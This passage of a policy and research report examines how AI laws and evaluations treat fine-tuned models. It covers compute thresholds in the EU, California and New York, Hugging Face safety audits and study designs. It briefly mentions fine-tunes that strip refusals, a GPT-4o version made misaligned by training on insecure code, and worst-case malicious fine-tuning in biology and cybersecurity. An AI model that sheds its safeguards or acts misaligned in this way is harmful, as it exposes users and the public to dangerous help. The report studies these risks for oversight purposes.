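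The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both are original developers, so these requests provide no public example of the AI Office applying the one-third criterion to a modifier.

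The criterion could also change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold.

### California and New York add the compute together

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and has been in force since January 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover "frontier models" trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with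 annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, with heavier duties above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{26}$ |
| Compute spent on a modification | Compared with the original compute | Added to the original compute | Added to the original compute |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | Without undue delay (systemic risk only) | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

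The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the state's compute threshold as covering the total compute used for the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's threshold as counting the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modifications "the developer applies".

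Whether a company is covered can depend on whether it did all the training itself. Suppose one company trains a model with $9\times10^{25}$ operations and then spends another $2\times10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning. The total is $1.1\times10^{26}$, so the company is covered in both states. If a second company does the reinforcement learning, the total is the same, but possibly neither company is covered. The National Law Review describes a frontier developer in New York as someone who trains such a model and uses, or intends to use, the statutory amount of computing, and neither company has used that much by itself.

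The Future of Privacy Forum mentions no such condition for California. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the law as covering developers who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Whether that includes a company that only fine-tunes one could be disputed. A narrow reading that excludes such companies seems more plausible, because a broad one would make a frontier developer of a hobbyist who ran LoRA for an afternoon on a model already above the threshold.

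In the EU, the second company wouldn't become a provider either, because it added only 22% of the original compute. But the first company would already have systemic-risk duties there, since its model was far above $10^{25}$ FLOP.

New York also requires a transparency report from frontier developers before they deploy a substantially modified frontier model. This rule can cover a modification that took little computing, but only if the company making it already counts as a frontier developer. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In November 2026, the state opened a portal where large developers must register, and its Attorney General set up a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the law (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

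### Is compute a good measure of change?

The Commission chose training compute largely because it is a practical measure. It combines the number of weights and the amount of data in one figure, which a developer can estimate without testing the model. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. It made the threshold relative because the same extra data requires more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It also expects a modification of this size to use a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. A high threshold also means that most fine-tuners do not take on the duties of a provider.

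A compute threshold can miss major changes in behaviour, because even a small fine-tune can cause them. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because fine-tunes that use about the same compute can behave very differently, as the insecure-code and secure-code versions of GPT-4o did. Quantisation uses no training compute, yet it brought back refusals in Perplexity's model.

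The Commission's underlying test concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk, not every kind of behaviour. A small model that writes more insults after training on Dolly has probably not changed in any of these respects. The criterion would face a more serious problem if a fine-tune using a tiny fraction of the original compute made one of the most advanced models willing to help with chemical weapons, which could raise systemic risk considerably. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider. But its FAQ presents the figure as the condition for becoming one, so it would be understandable if a modifier relied on it.

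Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explored measuring the change in behaviour directly. One method scores both models on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

$$d=\sum_i\left|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}\right|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ and $C_{a,i}$ are the original and altered models' levels of capability $i$. The other method compares the probabilities the two models give to each option in multiple-choice questions, and corrects for chance:

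$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is their observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average probabilities of a correct answer. If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.6. The two methods can disagree. A fine-tune may get the same number of questions right as its parent but different ones, which lowers $\kappa$ while leaving $d$ near zero.

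Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model. But those scores would miss much of what matters here, since a model that has lost its refusals may be as capable as before. The researchers acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work. They also set no threshold for either method because they regard setting one as a policy decision.

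If legal duties depended on direct measurement rather than compute, modifiers would have to run extensive tests just to find out whether they had any duties, and the answer could depend on the benchmark. Compute is still a poor way to decide whose model needs a safety test, though it seems reasonable for deciding who must write documentation.

### Regulating the developer or the modifier

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies for the EU and the UK. Its "downstream developers" include people who fine-tune a model or modify it in other ways, such as by building software around it.

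Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But modifiers are numerous, spread across the world and often small, and they may know too little about the original model to recognise a new risk. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest limiting these duties to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

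Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against risky modifications, by adding safeguards or restricting what modifiers can do. Original developers are far fewer than modifiers and generally have more resources. However, they can't predict every modification, and strict rules might lead them to forbid harmless ones. If their precautions failed, the regulator might have no power over the modifier. Restrictions are much easier to enforce when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. If the weights are published, the duty would have to cover what the developer tests and builds in before release.

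The lightest option is to pass no new rules for modifiers and instead clarify how existing liability law applies to them or issue voluntary guidance. This avoids extra burdens but may not reduce the risks enough. Modifiers are already subject to some laws, such as EU data protection law, which applies to personal data used in fine-tuning.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and rules on modification risks as part of any regulation of original developers. They would add targeted duties for modifiers if modifiers could still raise risk to unacceptable levels. The EU already regulates both original providers and the largest modifications. It justifies the threshold for modifications partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how one that large will change systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller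 ones. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

### A legal provider need not be the cause

Evaluators can ask a model's legal provider for documents, but the provider's identity is not reliable evidence of where a behaviour came from. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can become the provider of a model it never modified if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product it sells there. Any bias in the model's weights would still come from the original developer's training.

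When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer might be treated as the one who modified it. If a company trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service and sold access to the result, the company's choice of data would have caused the misalignment. But OpenAI would control the weights, which the Commission regards as a potentially important factor in deciding who made a modification.

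The law also counts models differently than researchers do. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version therefore count as one model, even though researchers compare the two to measure the effect of post-training.

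## When does leaving fine-tunes out mislead, and what can a study do instead?

A study that tests only original models can support claims about what a developer made. It gives a wrong or incomplete answer if the question is what users of open models encounter, how bad a released model could become, or whether specialised tuning helps.

### What users of open models meet

Many people who use an open model run a version that its original developer never tested. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) mainly wanted to build a patch that restores lost refusals, but they first had to measure how much safety some of these fine-tuned versions had lost.

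They started with a census of Hugging Face on 7 January 2026. Among recent text-generating models with one to two billion weights, they picked the four with the most fine-tunes: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They found 2,688 derivatives of these four and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words about fine-tuning or safety. A language model then checked each card for the task, the method, the training dataset and any safety measures. Only 362 cards named the dataset, 147 covered safety measures, and 65 covered all four topics.

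The researchers hand-picked a small, varied set of fine-tunes from those with better-documented model cards, and later dropped the Gemma and DeepSeek families. That left seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, or 0.6% of the 1,815 derivatives they had found for those two models.

Each model responded to prompts from five public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar attacks. The safety score is the percentage of prompts the model didn't comply with, averaged over the five collections. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama scored 55.8. The table shows how the other Llama models differed from it in score and in the weights of one matrix in a middle layer.

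| Model | Purpose | Change in safety score (points) | Difference in weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | 2.4% |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other programs | −1.1 | 0.9% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | 3.4% |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | 3.8% |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other programs | −5.7 | 1.3% |
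| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta's base model) | Predicting text | −17.5 | 18.3% |

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points, but they count Meta's own base model as one of the eight fine-tunes. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

The last column shows that two of the fine-tunes, code-instruct and Aegis-SFT-DPO, are exactly as far from Meta's instruction-tuned model as the base model is, while the other five are much closer. The makers of those two probably started from the base model. If so, Aegis-SFT-DPO is about 3 points safer than the base model it was trained from, and code-instruct is about 14 points safer. The other five fine-tunes lost only 0.9 points on average, so most of the reported loss would come from models that never had Meta's safety training.

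For someone who downloads Aegis-SFT-DPO, this makes no difference, because the model is much less safe than Meta's chat model either way.

The four Qwen fine-tunes were 0.7 points safer than their parent on average, but a coding model lost 13.5 points and a tool-calling model gained 18.5. The fine-tunes also refused far more harmless requests, and the average score for accepting such requests fell from 46.4 to 26.3. In two smaller checks, safety rose by 1.4 points for four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 for four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B.

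All these numbers are noisy. Three language models judged the answers, and in a check of about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22%. No humans labelled a sample. The researchers also gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, so the scores don't show how the models behave with their makers' settings.

Han and Takahashi warn that their panel is not a random sample of Hugging Face and that its average isn't a rate for all fine-tunes. It is hard to tell which way the selection biases the result, because people who document their models may take more care than others, but the researchers also deliberately included some unsafe models. Still, the Llama fine-tunes scored between about 42 and 62, so a test of Meta's model alone would not reliably predict the score of any particular fine-tune.

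### How bad a released model could become

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers must consider a range of possible variants before release, not just the model they plan to publish. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

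One can write the quantity of interest as

$$R(W)=\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{A}} c(W+\Delta)$$

where $c$ is some dangerous capability and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every change to the weights that a determined person could afford to make. Testing the original model gives only $c(W)$, which can't be higher than $R(W)$ and may be much lower. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still know the answer. An average over existing fine-tunes is no substitute, because one person can make a dangerous version and share it with everyone else.

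OpenAI tried to estimate this maximum before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model further to find out how capable a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, the resulting versions were less capable than o3, a proprietary model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold, and they added little to what existing open models could do. This result was one of several factors in OpenAI's decision to release the weights of gpt-oss. It did not release the further-trained versions.

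Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same training. The comparison therefore understates what people could already have done with those models, and so exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk. More seriously, no set of attempts can prove that nobody will find a better one. OpenAI used its own best training methods, so its estimate is more convincing than one from a quick attempt, but it is still only a lower bound on $R(W)$.

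The conclusion about gpt-oss also applies only to the time of its release, because it depends on which other models were available then. But the study answered a question that no test of the released version could have answered, and the developer was well placed to ask that question while it could still change its plans.

### Whether specialised tuning helps

To find out whether specialised tuning helps, a researcher needs both the fine-tune and a model without that tuning. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, on health, finance and local culture. Three people judged each answer or pair of answers, giving about 90,000 judgements.

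Most of the models built for Indian languages were fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. The study also included the instruction-tuned versions of those three models to measure how much the extra tuning had helped. These versions ranked last in every language, below the fine-tunes, while GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B ranked highest. A study of only the original models would have correctly found that Llama-2 7B was bad at Hindi, but readers might have wrongly concluded that it was a poor starting point for a Hindi model.

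If a fine-tune's maker started from the base model, comparing the fine-tune with the instruction-tuned version doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because the difference also includes whatever Meta, Mistral AI or Google did in post-training. Llama-3 8B, a newer general model, also ranked in the middle, so waiting for the next release could apparently help as much as fine-tuning the old one.

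Testing the original model alongside its fine-tunes also helped to locate the source of a fault. When Watts and colleagues ran an automated test with Hindi prompts, Gemma and its fine-tunes produced the most toxic text. If they had tested only the fine-tunes, readers might have blamed the toxicity on the people who made them.

Early comparisons in medicine found little or no benefit from adapting models to the field. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested seven medical language models against the original models they were built from on medical questions, with three solved examples in each prompt. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered ten medical language models.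 When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the exam task, the medical model did better by only 1.6% on average.

More recent results are better. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, its medical version, on 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With the same prompts and settings, MedGemma got 53.3% right, 6.8 points more than Gemma, or about 87 more questions. Google makes both models, so the result shows that medical tuning can work but not that third parties do it well.

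Tuning can help a model without making it the best choice. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B and another medical model, BioMed-R1-8B, improved on their parent models by about 17% and 20% in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score. A hospital choosing a model would care most about the ranking, while someone deciding whether to tune Qwen3-8B would learn more from how much the tuned models improved on their parents.

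The benefit also depends on what information the model receives. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Automatic judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions to Gemma's when both models worked from memory, but showed no significant preference when the models received source material. Buskila also added retrieved passages to the prompt, which didn't significantly help either model. His passages were explanations from a different set of exam questions, so they may often have lacked the necessary fact.

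### Four study designs

| Design | Question it answers | Cost | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original models only | What did the developer produce? | Low, since there are few models to test | Misses the variation among versions people use |
| Each fine-tune with its parent | What did the later training change? | Testing both models and establishing the parent | Favours fine-tunes with documented parents |
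| Sampling weighted by downloads | What does a typical downloaded model do? | Download records and tests of many versions | Counts automated downloads as people |
| The same task training for every model first | What could each model do after adaptation? | Training every model, which requires its weights | Results depend on the training data chosen |

Comparing a fine-tune with its parent has a statistical advantage. Although relatives make poor separate observations, their resemblance makes a difference between them easier to measure. Suppose both models answer the same $q$ questions, their scores on a question each have variance $\sigma^2$, and these scores correlate at $r$. The variance of the difference between their averages is

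$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{q}$$

When two models' scores correlate at $r$ = 0.8, a researcher needs only a fifth as many questions to compare them as with two uncorrelated models. But each fine-tune has to be compared with the model it was trained from. In the Llama audit, comparing every fine-tune with Meta's instruction-tuned model probably made two improvements look like losses.

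Weighting by downloads makes sense for claims about use. If model $i$ has $d_i$ downloads and scores $y_i$, the weighted average is

$$\bar{y}_d=\frac{\sum_i d_i y_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Suppose three models have 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 downloads, and comply with 5%, 20% and 60% of harmful requests. The plain average is 28.3%, but the average weighted by downloads is 6.9%. If half of the first model's downloads came from scripts, removing those downloads would raise the weighted average to 8.5%.

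Download counts include automated calls, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes in its study of popular Hugging Face models. Its findings hardly changed when the researchers removed the most extreme cases. This suggests that outliers didn't drive the findings, but it doesn't measure how many of the other downloads came from people. Download counts also don't measure how long people use a model, since some run it for months after downloading it once and others delete it the same day.

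A sample of popular models won't show what the best fine-tunes can do either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that popular models didn't consistently outperform less popular ones. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) tested more than 2,000 models, comparing fine-tunes only with others from the same family tree. Every tree contained little-used models that were better at general tasks than the popular versions. Someone who tests only popular fine-tunes could therefore miss the good ones and wrongly conclude that tuning adds little.

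### Giving every model the same training first

A model can score well because it is more capable or because it has had more practice at that kind of test. Giving every model the same practice through further fine-tuning should remove the second advantage.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They checked that no developer's report mentioned fine-tuning. They then modelled accuracy $A$ on a benchmark as

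$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures how much better the newer models are at equal compute.

As released, the newer models were ahead by 7.3 points on the MMLU exam questions and 19.1 points on the GSM8K maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points and were no longer statistically significant.

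The likely explanation is that the newer base models had already been trained in ways that prepared them for the benchmarks. Some developers had included instruction data in pretraining, and others had chosen pretraining text partly by how much it raised benchmark scores. Excluding every fine-tune therefore did not make the comparison fair, because the original models already differed in the way the exclusion was meant to prevent.

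Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by creating the same kind of gap on purpose. They fine-tuned a group of older models on the two tasks, and these models then outscored the versions without that fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training of both groups reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

They also found evidence that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, but they outperformed older ones when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with the options listed. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better on the original questions too.

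The method can also be applied to fine-tunes. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, looked at models that others had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. Their published scores averaged about 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same kind of extra training, most of the gap disappeared. But DeepSeek's distillation of R1 kept its lead, which suggests that it had gained some real ability from its teacher. The 27 points may also partly reflect differences in how the papers ran their tests.

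The results of fine-tuning depend heavily on the training data. Wang and Heckel trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that needs only one solved example. The model is first trained on that example, then on the benchmark's own questions, with rewards for answers that match its most common answer. Changing the solved example moved the result by less than a point. Although the method trains on the test questions, it uses no other correct answers, and scores were almost the same on questions held back from training.

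The extra computing is small compared with pretraining. Three passes through the 200 million tokens of maths data come to 0.03% of the tokens in a two-trillion-token pretraining run. But the researcher has to train every model in the study, which takes far more memory than running the models, and can't include models whose weights are private.

*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) describes the result as a measure of a model's potential, but still recommends direct testing for people who want to know how a model performs as it is. The method is also a bad choice for studying refusals or toxicity, because the added training could change the behaviour being measured, as the harmless Dolly data did in Gemma-2B.

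### What to report

Whichever design a study uses, readers need a few details to judge what its results apply to.

- The exact repository and commit (the code for one version of the files), not just a product name such as "DeepSeek R1 32B".
- The parent, and whether the researchers know it from a model card or from a test of the weights.
- The numerical precision. Buskila states that he tested both models as 4-bit copies, so nobody need assume that his scores apply to the full versions.
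- The host, meaning the company or program that ran the model, along with the prompt format and any system prompt. Buskila names Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.
- The selection rule and the reason for it. "We tested base models because we are studying pretraining" is enough, and it lets a reader object if the conclusions are about chatbots.
- The population to which the conclusion applies. For the Llama part of the audit, that is seven documented fine-tunes of one small model, not community fine-tunes in general.
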